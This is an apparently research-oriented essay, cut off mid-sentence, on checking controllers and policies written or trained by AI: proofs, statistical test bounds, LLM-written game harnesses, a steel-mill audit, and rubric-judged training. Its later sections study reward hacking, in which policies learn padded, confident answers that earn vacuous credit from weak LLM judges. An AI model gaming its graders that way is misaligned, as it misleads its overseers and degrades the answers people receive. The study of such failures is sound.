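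The specification can also be wrong. The two-neuron network satisfies its contract by keeping the tank above level 7.9 almost all the time. If the tank is meant to absorb storm water, keeping it that full is close to the worst thing the network could do, and no check against the limits of 1 and 9 would reveal the problem. The Warsaw landing logic had this kind of fault.

The objection is right that proof leaves some risk behind, but "merely" undersells the change. Before the proof, a failure could come from any of a huge number of possible network behaviours. Afterwards, what remains is a short list of written assumptions, and engineers can often check those while the system runs. For the tank, rearranging the model gives the disturbance after every step:

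d = x' − x − u + 1.

If the level was 8.0, the controller pumped in 0.9 and the level is now 8.4, then d was 0.5. This single step shows that the assumption has failed, so the system can raise an alarm or switch to the fallback. Engineers therefore get clear feedback on the environment as well as on the controller.

The check detects a large disturbance only after it has happened, which is too late if the tank was at level 9. To survive one unexpected disturbance of 0.5, the designer has to leave room in advance by using the stricter limit u ≤ 9.5 − x. If each sensor reading can be wrong by 0.1, the calculated disturbance can be wrong by 0.2, so a permitted disturbance of 0.2 may look like 0.4. The operator then has to accept either some false alarms or some missed ones.

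Engineers can also check certificates during operation. At each step, the monitor built by Henzinger and colleagues works out where the satellite could be over the next few seconds and verifies the certificate only there. This took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and a decision was due every 100 milliseconds. For one certificate that had already failed a full check, the monitor found faults from 5 of 323 starting points when looking 4 seconds ahead, and from 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead. It also found faults in the certificate that the two-hour check could not resolve. A flawed certificate does not necessarily mean a collision is imminent, because the certificate may still be valid along the satellite's actual path.

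The monitor predicts the satellite's motion from a model, so it inherits any errors in that model. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that the fallback may not act in time when a system is already close to the edge of its safe region. A runtime check of this kind cannot show whether the limits were sensible.

How well the reply works depends on how soon a failed assumption becomes detectable. In the tank example, this happens within one step. A lender that assumes next year's borrowers will behave like last year's can compare the two groups' applications immediately, but must wait months or years to learn whether similar applicants still repay at the same rate.

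## Tests and simulation of controllers trained or written by AI

Engineers can test a controller by running it in a simulator or on the real machine and checking what happens. They don't have to write down how its environment works, so they can test systems that are too big or complicated to prove anything about. Simulators can run thousands of cases quickly, and language models can now write and revise controllers fast enough to use all those results.

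### What a clean record shows

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A hundred trials without a failure therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, and a thousand give 0.3%. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in twenty.

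The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Showing that a controller fails less than once in a million cases takes three million trials without a failure, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on most physical machines.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the conditions of use, and that the engineer chose the controller before looking at the results. Automated search can violate the last assumption. A controller that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 59 trials in a row. If a search produces 100 such controllers and tests each one, about five will pass and seem to have a failure rate below 5%.

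Many test sets are also small. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve a 59-line program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a neural network trained by a standard method. The search scored each program on ten landing attempts. If the success rates also come from ten attempts each, the program landed successfully only one more time than the network, and a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

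### Testing until the record is long enough

Statistical model checking turns this arithmetic into a stopping rule. The engineer picks a tolerable failure probability ε and a tolerable chance δ of accepting a controller that fails more often than that. Random trials then continue until one fails or n have succeeded, where n is the smallest number that satisfies (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. With ε and δ both at 1%, n is 459.

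*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds a training method around such a rule. The method starts with a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. An evolution strategy trains a neural network on them by nudging its weights in many random directions, running every variant in the simulator, and moving the weights towards the variants that did better. When the network meets all its requirements on this set, the method tests it on fresh random scenarios. Any scenario the network fails joins the training set, and training resumes. The method stops after well over 1,000 fresh scenarios in a row without a failure.

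A failure here means breaking a safety limit or scoring below a declared minimum. The resulting certificate gives 99% confidence that the controller fails in at most 1% of scenarios.

Curcio and colleagues tried the method on simulated walking and running robots. For a humanoid, the certified minimum score was 12,240, above the best average they found in the literature for conventional training, 11,888. For a four-legged robot it was 6,505, well below the best average of 10,133. They also tested 25 trained controllers from a public library, checking only whether the robot stayed out of unsafe states such as falling over. Six passed, none of them for a humanoid. Certification takes a lot of computation, though. The humanoid took almost 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, while conventional methods took between 5 and 20 hours on one graphics card.

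The paper's claim that its humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state" is stronger than its certificate supports. The certificate allows for a robot that falls in one scenario out of 200, although such a robot would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000 scenarios without a fall. Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. Each round has up to a 1% chance of passing a controller that fails too often, so over ten rounds the chance of accepting a bad one could reach almost 10%. Lowering δ to 0.1% fixes this and, under the stopping rule above, raises the minimum number of trials without a failure only from 459 to 688.

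### Legal moves as a crisp contract

Language models often play a game with some skill but still break its rules. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, in a Kaggle chess competition came from illegal moves. It is easy to write a contract that requires the model to submit only legal moves when given a correct description of the position. The feedback is also clear, since the game software immediately accepts or rejects each move and nobody disputes the result.

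Lou and colleagues had Flash write its own safeguard, a harness, which is code that sits between a model and its task. The harness contains one function that proposes moves and another that checks whether a move is legal. Ten copies of the game run for up to 1,000 steps, stopping at the first illegal move or crash. The system selects up to five failed steps, summarises the errors and passes them with the code to the model, which writes a new version. If the checking function accepted an illegal move, the model revises both functions. If it correctly rejected the move, the model revises only the function that proposed it.

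The system keeps all the versions in a tree. It usually revises versions with a high share of legal moves next, but sometimes tries less promising ones. The search took 14.5 rounds on average, but 64 for chess.

The tests covered 145 text games. The researchers removed the list of available moves from some games' descriptions so that the code could not copy it. They then ran each finished harness for 1,000 steps on each of 10 random seeds, and none made an illegal move.

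For one game, that is about 10,000 moves. If the moves were independent, the 3/n rule would put the rate of illegal moves below 0.03%, and a player making 40 moves would break a rule in at most about 1.2% of games. But each position follows from the one before, so moves from the same game tend to exercise the same parts of the code. If a chess harness mishandles en passant, a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after a particular enemy move, a test of 10,000 moves would miss the fault if the opportunity never arose.

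In the worst case, each seed counts as a single trial, and ten clean trials only bound the failure rate at 26% per 1,000-step run. The right figure lies between these extremes and depends on how varied the positions were. Pooling all 145 games gives 1.45 million moves, but nine of the games are versions of the number puzzle 2048, and clean play in those is no evidence about chess.

The score also counts only the illegal moves that got through. A filter that wrongly refused to let anyone castle could still score 100%.

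With the harness, Flash won 56.3% and lost 38.2% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games. Lou and colleagues also had Flash write complete programs that could play 16 one-player games without a language model. These averaged 0.870 points, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2-High, a much larger OpenAI model. However, the programs scored higher than GPT-5.2-High in three games, lower in five and the same in eight, and GPT-5.2-High played each game only five times because of the cost. Overall, the programs performed about as well as GPT-5.2-High and cost almost nothing to run.

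### A steel-rolling program that was safe and got stuck

A rolling mill thins a hot slab of steel by passing it between rollers several times. Before each pass, a controller chooses how many millimetres to take off, how long to wait and how fast to turn the rollers. It has to reach a target thickness while keeping the temperature and the grain of the metal close to their targets. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write controllers for a simulated mill. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro in nearly all runs. The simulator allows 25 passes per job and treats any reduction below 1 mm as no pass at all.

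In each round, the model typically proposed three strategies, picked one and wrote it as a Python program. It then received the program's results on eight jobs, broken down by type of error. The best program from 52 separate search runs and 730 rounds scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller. On 81 test jobs, the program scored 60.9 and the hand-written controller 46.7.

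Siboni and colleagues then audited 174 programs: 18 from the run that produced the best one and 156 from a separate search with 15 restarts. A solver of the kind used for proofs about neural networks checked three safety properties:

- No pass takes the slab below its target thickness.
- No pass takes off more than the mill's limit.
- No pass takes off a negative amount.

It proved all three properties for every program. This is a limited result, because it hardly depends on how a program chooses its reductions. The simulator gives each program a list of permitted reductions, and the proof shows that everything on the list satisfies the three properties. The properties also don't cover the forces inside the mill. On the 81 test jobs, the best program exceeded the torque limit 11 times and the force limit twice, while the hand-written controller exceeded the two limits four times combined.

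The more serious problem appeared on 42 jobs outside the conditions used in the search. The best program never finished five of them. Three had unusually thin targets, and two changed several conditions at once. On one job, rolling a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm, this is what happened:

1. The slab reached 5.400015 mm, leaving 3.400015 mm to remove.
2. Permitted reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest one available was 3.4 mm.
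3. The program has a finishing rule that removes everything left, provided the amount is no larger than the largest permitted reduction. It was larger by 0.000015 mm, or 15 nanometres, so the program skipped the rule.
4. The program fell back on a gentle rule that removes about 9.5% of the thickness, which came to 0.5 mm.
5. The simulator treated 0.5 mm as no pass. The thickness stayed the same, and the program made the same choice until it ran out of passes.

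All of those choices satisfied the three proved properties, as would a program that always took off 0 mm. The three are safety properties, which forbid bad events, and the audit had no progress property requiring the job to move forward. Siboni and colleagues give a progress property that would have revealed the stall. It requires the program to take off at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill permits a 1 mm pass.

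The proofs covered only targets between 5 and 15 mm, so the 2 mm job was outside their scope, but the flaw also affects targets within it. With a 5 mm target, the program takes off 2.0 mm when the slab is at 7.00 mm but commands a cut of only 0.7 mm when it is at 7.05 mm. A slab that arrived at 7.05 mm would get stuck as well.

The stalls were hard to see in the average scores. Among the 156 programs from the second search, those that did well on the 81 test jobs also tended to do well on the 42 shifted ones (a rank correlation of 0.94). Even with its stalls, the best program averaged 41.8 on the shifted jobs, compared with 37.2 for the hand-written controller. But it finished only 37 of the 42 jobs, while the hand-written controller finished 40. An unfinished job can leave a hot slab stuck in the mill, so an operator would probably prefer the hand-written controller.

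One remedy is to keep several programs, simulate all of them on each new job and use whichever does best, though the mill then depends on the simulator for every new job. A set of four programs from the first group finished 41 of the 42 shifted jobs, and a set of four from the second group finished all 42.

### Faults in the audit tool

Auditing so many programs also exposed five defects in the audit tool, which Siboni and colleagues fixed before reporting their totals. Four of the defects caused false alarms or crashes. In one case, the tool generated lists of permitted waiting times and speeds that were one entry too short, so 11 sound programs appeared to break the safety properties.

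The fifth defect produced false proofs. When the tool could not translate a line of a program for the solver, it kept the variable's old value. For the best program, this meant that it analyzed a controller that always sets a reduction of 0 mm. It therefore certified that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction, although the real program breaks this rule between 7.00 and 7.05 mm. The tool certified the same property for 62 other programs in the same faulty way.

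After the repair, the solver could not settle the property for any of the 174 programs, but random testing found 13 that violate it. Testing missed the best program's violation because none of the 207 test inputs revealed it. A working check of a property already on the list could therefore have pointed to the cause of the stall. A second check had passed all 174 programs because it compared a formula with itself. People tend to investigate false alarms, but they have no reason to look further when a proof succeeds. Once corrected, the second check proved its property for 98 programs.

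### Reading the simulator's source code

By late 2026, coding agents could write controllers directly from a simulator's source code. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model*. They gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6 Astra, the code of 16 simulated tasks, including mazes, walking robots and team combat. The agent's programs beat a standard learning method on 15 of them, usually with much less simulated experience. In a maze with a locked door, the agent needed an average of 1,789 simulated steps to reach an 80% success rate, while the better of two learning methods needed 400,000.

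Access to the source code only partly explains the agent's results. Without it, working only from task descriptions and practice, the agent did worse on eight tasks, better on three and equally well on five. The code mattered more where feedback was scarce. In a simulated kitchen, the agent could not practise and had only recordings, few of which showed a complete success. Programs written with the source code finished all four chores in 92% of runs, compared with 3% for programs written without it.

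An agent that reads the simulator's code can also build details of the simulator into the controller. The code for a four-room maze specifies exactly one doorway in each inner wall, so the agent's program infers solid wall in places it has not seen. This shortened the average route from 34.4 actions to 28.4. In contract terms, the program relies on an unwritten assumption that each inner wall has only one doorway. That assumption would be wrong in a building with two doors in one wall, and no test in the original maze could reveal the error.

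Changes to what the controller observes caused similar failures. In the locked-door maze, a program written for a 7-by-7 view succeeded every time with that view but never with a 5-by-5 one. The agent fixed this in a single rewrite, without further practice. In an eight-against-nine battle, shortening the units' sight cut the win rate from 85% to 4%, and after a rewrite it was about 2%. Zhang and colleagues also warn that differences between the available model and the actual environment can make such policies unreliable.

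In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) withheld the physics from a language model and let it learn from the results of its own attempts. On six Atari games, 72% of attempts scored below the best program found so far in the same run, so keeping the best version was essential. Every revision ran without crashing or returning an invalid action, so a check for working code would have passed all of them, including the many that made play worse.

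The resulting programs were fairly robust to some changes. Three controllers for the game Flappy Bird kept the bird flying under stronger gravity, added drag and narrower gaps. They failed under reversed gravity, even after the researchers refitted their numerical settings, because it required a program with a different structure.

### Access rules, where a checker can cover every request

In computer security, a policy is a set of rules about who may do what with which resource. It permits or refuses each request, so it is also a policy in the control sense, but there is no physics to simulate. A symbolic checker can therefore cover every possible request by reasoning about whole sets of requests instead of trying them one by one.

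Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, studied policies that language models write in Cedar, a language for access-control rules. In one of their examples, finance managers may make payments only in business hours and only for approved invoices, but approval isn't required when the manager is working from the company network. The obvious way to write this exception is to add a separate rule permitting payments from the company network, which is valid code but also permits payments at midnight.

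The checker uses three kinds of test. Let P be the requests that the policy permits, D the kind of request under test, and R a reference set:

- A ceiling, P ∩ D ⊆ R, prevents the policy from permitting anything beyond R.
- A floor, R ∩ D ⊆ P, requires it to permit everything in R.
- A liveness test, P ∩ R ∩ D ≠ ∅, requires it to permit at least one such request, so that work can continue.

A policy that refuses everyone stays within every upper limit but fails the liveness tests. The steel-rolling audit set upper limits on what a program could do but did not require it to finish the job.

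On 375 test requirements, GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 98% of the time and passed the full set of checks 34% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 31%. Both models passed around 70% of the individual checks, so most of their policies were partly right, but a partly right policy can still lack an important rule, such as the limit on payments at midnight.

When a ceiling or floor fails, the checker can usually supply a request that the policy handles wrongly. Zhou and colleagues used this to train smaller models. A model with 9 billion parameters scored 42.9% after training on correct examples. Further training on a pass-or-fail verdict raised this only to 43.5%, partly because all the model's attempts failed on about a third of the training requirements, leaving no success to learn from. Turning the failed checks and wrongly handled requests into hints raised the score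 to 46.9%, or 15 more requirements than after training on correct examples alone. This is modest evidence that detailed feedback helps more than a bare verdict, since each method had only one training run. Two other methods received the same descriptions of failed checks and gained almost nothing, so how a method uses the detail also matters.

The checker compares a policy with the checks someone generated from the requirement, so validation is still needed to establish whether those checks capture what the organisation wants.

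### Stating what each check leaves out

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software agents, uses the term "oracle adequacy" for the problem of whether a test captures the intended task. An oracle is whatever decides if a test passed. The survey describes several ways a test can fall short. For example, an agent may exploit gaps in a test suite, or a check of the final screen may miss an unacceptable action along the way. The survey proposes that every check should state what it verifies, what it cannot verify and how much confidence it provides. Each accepted action would then carry a record of the checks run, the untested regions and the remaining risks.

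Such a record for the best rolling program might look like this:

| Check | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Solver proof | Three limits on each reduction, for targets of 5 to 15 mm | Progress, force and torque, program crashes |
| 207 test inputs | Single decisions, including seven hand-picked edge cases | Complete jobs, and faults confined to a narrow range |
| 81 test jobs | Complete jobs with one condition changed at a time | Thinner targets, several changes at once |
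| 42 shifted jobs | Thin and thick targets, combined changes | Anything the simulator gets wrong |

A buyer who read the first row would know to ask whether the program always finishes. The proposal is limited, though, because people can only declare the omissions they have thought of. Siboni and colleagues report the missing progress property alongside the stall that exposed it. Declarations are therefore useful for passing on known gaps, but finding new ones requires tests under conditions that differ from those used to develop the controller.

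### From the simulator to the real machine

All four rows of that table concern a simulated mill. The risk that remains on a real one has a simple bound:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + D,

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality assign to any event. More simulated trials tighten the estimate of the first term but leave D unchanged. Suppose a controller fails in at most 1% of simulated days, and 5% of real days bring conditions that the simulator never produces. If the other days match the simulator, the controller could fail on almost 6% of real days, however many simulated days it has passed.

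Engineers often add random noise to a simulator so that controllers learn to tolerate small errors. Curcio and colleagues disturbed their robots' sensors and motors by about 1% and trained new controllers, and the certified minimum for the humanoid fell from 12,240 to 10,978. Training with noise protects against real errors that resemble the noise, which a sensor stuck at one value does not. The steel-rolling programs finished every job in a test with up to 5% noise, but the test had only nine runs per noise level, and nine runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%. None of the nine runs used a target below 5 mm, where the stalls occurred.

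Simulators can also contain mistakes. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 websites that language models had generated for training web agents. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, such as broken links and contradictory records, and an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks set on them. Automated checking and repair raised this to 94.8%. Before the repairs, an agent could get erroneous feedback, receiving a failing mark even when it did everything right.

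Trials on the real machine measure its failure rate, but 30 runs without a failure only put an upper bound of about 10% on it. Those runs are often more useful for checking the simulator. If a slab's measured thickness after a pass through the mill clearly differs from the simulated thickness, that one slab is enough to show that the model is wrong. Insulin controllers allow a similar check, because a patient's glucose readings can reveal errors in the simulated patient within hours.

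## Experiments on learning from delayed, wrong or incomplete feedback

A glucose sensor can show within hours that a simulation of a patient was wrong, but no instrument can grade a medical explanation or a legal memo. Developers who train language models for such work often use another language model to grade the answers, which is fast but sometimes produces wrong grades. In forecasting, people rarely dispute whether a predicted event happened, but they may have to wait months to find out.

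### How a verifier's errors change the score

Suppose a verifier passes a fraction α of wrong answers and fails a fraction β of right ones. If a policy answers correctly with probability p, its expected score is

score = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α − β)p.

If a verifier passes a fraction α of wrong answers and rejects a fraction β of right ones, a policy with accuracy p gets an expected score of (1 − β)p + α(1 − p). This score rises with p as long as α + β is below 1. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, policies with accuracies of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.45 and 0.52. The more accurate policy still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. Detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many graded answers, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. If α + β equals 1, the score no longer depends on accuracy, and above 1 the less accurate policy scores higher.

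This assumes that α and β are the same for every policy. Training can break that assumption because it reinforces whatever raises the score. Suppose the policy with accuracy 0.5 learns a confident, well-organised style that raises α to 0.4. It now scores 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60 and beats the policy with accuracy 0.6. Any policy with this style and an accuracy above 0.3 would also beat that policy. When the score rises without a matching improvement in the task, researchers call it reward hacking.

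Learning should therefore survive random errors fairly well, and do much worse when a policy can affect which errors the verifier makes.

### Training with cheap judges

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of written criteria with positive or negative weights. A judge, a language model acting as the verifier, marked each criterion as met or unmet. For the medical questions, the reward was the sum of the met criteria's weights divided by the total positive weight.

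The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A policy wrote eight answers to each question, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Only score differences within the group matter, so a judge that scores all eight answers too high by the same amount does not affect training.

The researchers tried 12 judges on the medical questions and fewer on the others. Three frontier models, the reference judges, then graded the finished policies on new questions, using those questions' rubrics. On average, policies trained with one inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored 0.01 below the best policy in each comparison and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, a reference judge, cost $133.20. However, the researchers singled out Gemma 4 26B after seeing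 the results, and they never trained a policy with a reference judge, which might have produced a better one.

The published precision and recall are enough to estimate α and β. The reference judges marked about 40 of every 100 medical criteria as met. Gemma 4 26B passed 83% of those, or about 33. These made up 67% of everything it passed (its precision), so it must also have passed about 16 of the 60 unmet criteria. That puts α at about 0.27 and β at 0.17. The table gives estimates of α and β for other judges, next to the final medical scores of the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with them. Before training, the policy scored 0.33.

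| Judge used in training | α | β | 1 − α − β | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The formula fits the last row well. LFM2 24B passed 73% of unmet criteria and 76% of met ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a criterion was met, and the policy barely changed. Smaller policies did worse with this grader. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy's score fell from 0.29 to 0.03, and its answers shrank from about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) to about one.

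The formula predicts results much less well at higher values of 1 − α − β. Qwen3 8B and Grok 4.20 have almost the same value, but training with Qwen3 8B produced the worst policy in the table and training with Grok 4.20 produced the best. Plesner and colleagues could not establish why training with Qwen3 8B collapsed. They also had no controlled repeats, so the smaller differences in the last column may be due to chance. The error rates come from a fixed set of answers and may have changed as each policy learned to write differently.

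Plesner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment on programming tasks that gives cleaner support for the formula. The experimenters reversed up to 20% of the test verdicts at random, and the policy finished within about one point of a policy trained on correct verdicts. At 20%, α and β are both 0.2, so 1 − α − β is 0.6. The errors did not depend on what the policy wrote, so it could not learn to cause them.

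A policy's improvement is weak evidence that its judge is good. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that a mathematics model improved even when its rewards were random, although under the formula random rewards should teach it nothing. Later researchers traced the gain to a bias in the training algorithm and to contamination, since the model had probably already seen the test material.

### A judge that got worse as training went on

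Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for errors that a policy could exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They trained it in each field once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models graded the policy's answers to test questions, using the same rubrics as the training judge. The policy never received the panel's grades.

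Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. The panel's grades imply that roughly 30% of the criteria were truly met. At that rate, GPT-4o-mini had an α of about 0.15 and a β of about 0.23, so 1 − α − β was about 0.62, slightly better than for Gemma 4 26B in the other experiment. The comparison is rough because the rubrics and questions differed, but GPT-4o-mini's initial error rates did not look alarming.

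In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or very close to it. With α and β fixed, the judge's score rises only when p does, so the judge's errors must have shifted in the policy's favour.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit, and measured the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Once a policy stops improving, few of its new credits are genuine, so the rejected share can grow even if α stays the same. The divergence between the two scores is therefore better evidence of hacking.

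In about a third of 53,447 false credits, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In about a fifth, the answer was on topic but did not make the required claim. The strong and weak judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

Average accuracy would not have predicted such a large difference. On a separate set of answers marked by medical experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on a 100-point measure of agreement and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, about the same as the panel's members.

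### Credit for content that isn't there

Fan and Yoon (2026) measured one of these weaknesses in *MetaRubric*. In one of their examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to come in for check-ups and whether that depends on the region. To meet one criterion, the answer has to ask where the patient lives. The policy wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still counted the criterion as met, which Fan and Yoon call "vacuous credit".

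The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had a language model delete everything that satisfied the criterion, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82% of the answers it had passed before the deletion. As a control, the researchers deleted generic statements instead and kept the required content, and GPT-4o-mini passed 93%. Including the required content raised the chance of a pass by only 11 percentage points. For a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 70% and 95%, a difference of 25 points.

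These rates apply to a selected group of answers, since all had already earned credit once and some may have lacked the content from the start. But they show that a single average α can mislead. A judge may catch most ordinary wrong answers and still pass most answers that sound relevant but leave out the substance, and training can push a policy towards those answers. When Fan and Yoon trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions with either judge, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of stronger judges fell.

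One remedy has the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest. A separate small model also tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's answer, which is hard if the facts are missing. Together with other changes, including rubrics that the system revises during training, these measures raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary rubric training. The gains on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, were only about 3 points. Counting only the lowest score also means that a single mistaken low score is enough to deny credit to a good answer.

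### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better judge cannot correct a rubric that leaves something important out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three frontier models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them.

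In ratings made without the rubrics, the trained policy's answers scored higher for completeness (up from 4.6 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale) but lower for factual correctness (down from 4.9 to 4.0) and conciseness (down from 5.7 to 2.8). The answers had become almost three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing every false statement that a good answer should avoid is much harder than listing ten facts that it should mention.

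The instructions to the judge models may have widened this gap, because scoring a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer favours the untrained model's style. No doctors compared the two sets of answers. On HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians and give more weight to penalties, overall quality fell much less, from 4.6 to 4.4. That fits the explanation about missing penalties, but the researchers did not test it by changing the weights.

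In the formula, α and β depend on what counts as a right answer. If a right answer is one that meets the rubric, a judge that applies the rubric perfectly has α = β = 0. If a right answer is one that helps the patient, the same judge passes some bad answers, and α rises as the policy learns to pad. Comparing one rubric-based judge with another can reveal only errors in applying the rubric. Finding where the judge is wrong about what helps the patient requires validation, in which somebody looks at the answers without the rubric.

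### How far the two findings conflict

The findings that "training is robust to erroneous rewards" and that "better judges don't prevent reward hacking" are mostly compatible, given the differences in experimental design. Plesner and colleagues' reference judges applied the rubrics, so their experiment could not have detected an incomplete rubric. There was a warning sign, though. In the legal and financial runs, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to almost 5,000, the maximum allowed, and by the end the limit was cutting off between 35% and 96% of them. We can't tell from the rubric scores whether the extra text was useful detail or padding.

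The length of training also matters, because a weak judge can be good enough for a short run but not for a long one. Plesner and colleagues' medical runs lasted about 100 steps and their other runs about 50. Mahmoud and colleagues trained for about 475 steps, with a similar number of questions per step, and tested their medical policies on HealthBench during training. At step 100, the policy trained with the weak judge was 1.2 points (out of 100) behind the one trained with the strong judge, about the same gap that Plesner and colleagues describe as small. By step 450, it was 3.9 points behind and had lost about a fifth of its earlier gain.

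Most of Plesner and colleagues' 12 judges produced improvements with an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Fan and Yoon saw quality fall with the same model and the same source of questions. Neither of their two judges was among the 12, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a developer who picks a judge outside the 12 can't assume that it will produce improvements too.

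### Using expensive verdicts sparingly

Wan and colleagues surveyed robot verifiers and found that credibility falls as availability rises. They list three ways to test a verifier. One can measure its agreement with human labels, the performance of the policy it trains, or its behaviour under a search for inputs that it scores wrongly. The third matters most for long training runs, because training is itself such a search.

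The survey's trade-off is between different kinds of verifier, such as people, fixed rules and learned models. Gemma 4 26B was almost 300 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 and trained good policies, but this doesn't contradict the trade-off because both are learned models. The difference between a doctor's verdict and any language model's is much larger than the difference between two language models' verdicts.

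Robot engineers often combine a verifier that is easy to run with a few judgments that take more effort to obtain. ThriftyDAgger, one of the systems in the survey, hands control to a person only when the situation is unfamiliar or failure seems likely, and it keeps the number of interventions within a fixed limit. Developers of language models could similarly have strong judges or experts check a sample of answers at intervals, some of them without the rubric, and could stop when those grades begin to fall. GPT-4o-mini's score was no use for deciding when to stop, because it was still rising after the panel's score had peaked.

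Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to produce those answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's peak in all four runs. The signal can show that a policy has stopped absorbing the rubric, but it doesn't measure whether the rubric is good.

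Another approach is to keep changing the target. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short fiction, adding a new criterion every 100 steps and always giving the newest one half the weight. A frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of stories instead of scoring each one. Progress stopped within a few hundred steps with a fixed rubric but continued past 1,000 with the changing one. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which is important evidence because they were not applying the training rubric. The method delays overfitting to any one criterion, but someone still has to write criteria that matter.

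### The cost of delay

Delay is easier to analyse than error because late feedback can still be correct. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) measures the effect of delay by regret, the difference between the reward a learner received and the reward it would have received by always choosing the single best option. The paper finds that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems, where each option's results follow fixed probabilities, and multiplies it in adversarial problems, where results may change in any way, including the way that is worst for the learner.

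As a stochastic example, suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and each result arrives 99 decisions late. The learner is never waiting for more than 99 results, so the delay makes it choose the worse option at most roughly 99 extra times. Each of those choices means 0.1 fewer successes on average, so the delay leads to at most about 10 fewer successes in total, whether the learner makes a thousand decisions or a million.

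In an adversarial problem, old results may say little about the present. One solution is to run 100 copies of an ordinary learning algorithm and let them take turns. By the time a copy's next turn comes, its last result has arrived, so each copy learns as if there were no delay. But each one makes only a hundredth of the decisions. If an algorithm without delay has a regret of √T after T decisions, the copies together have

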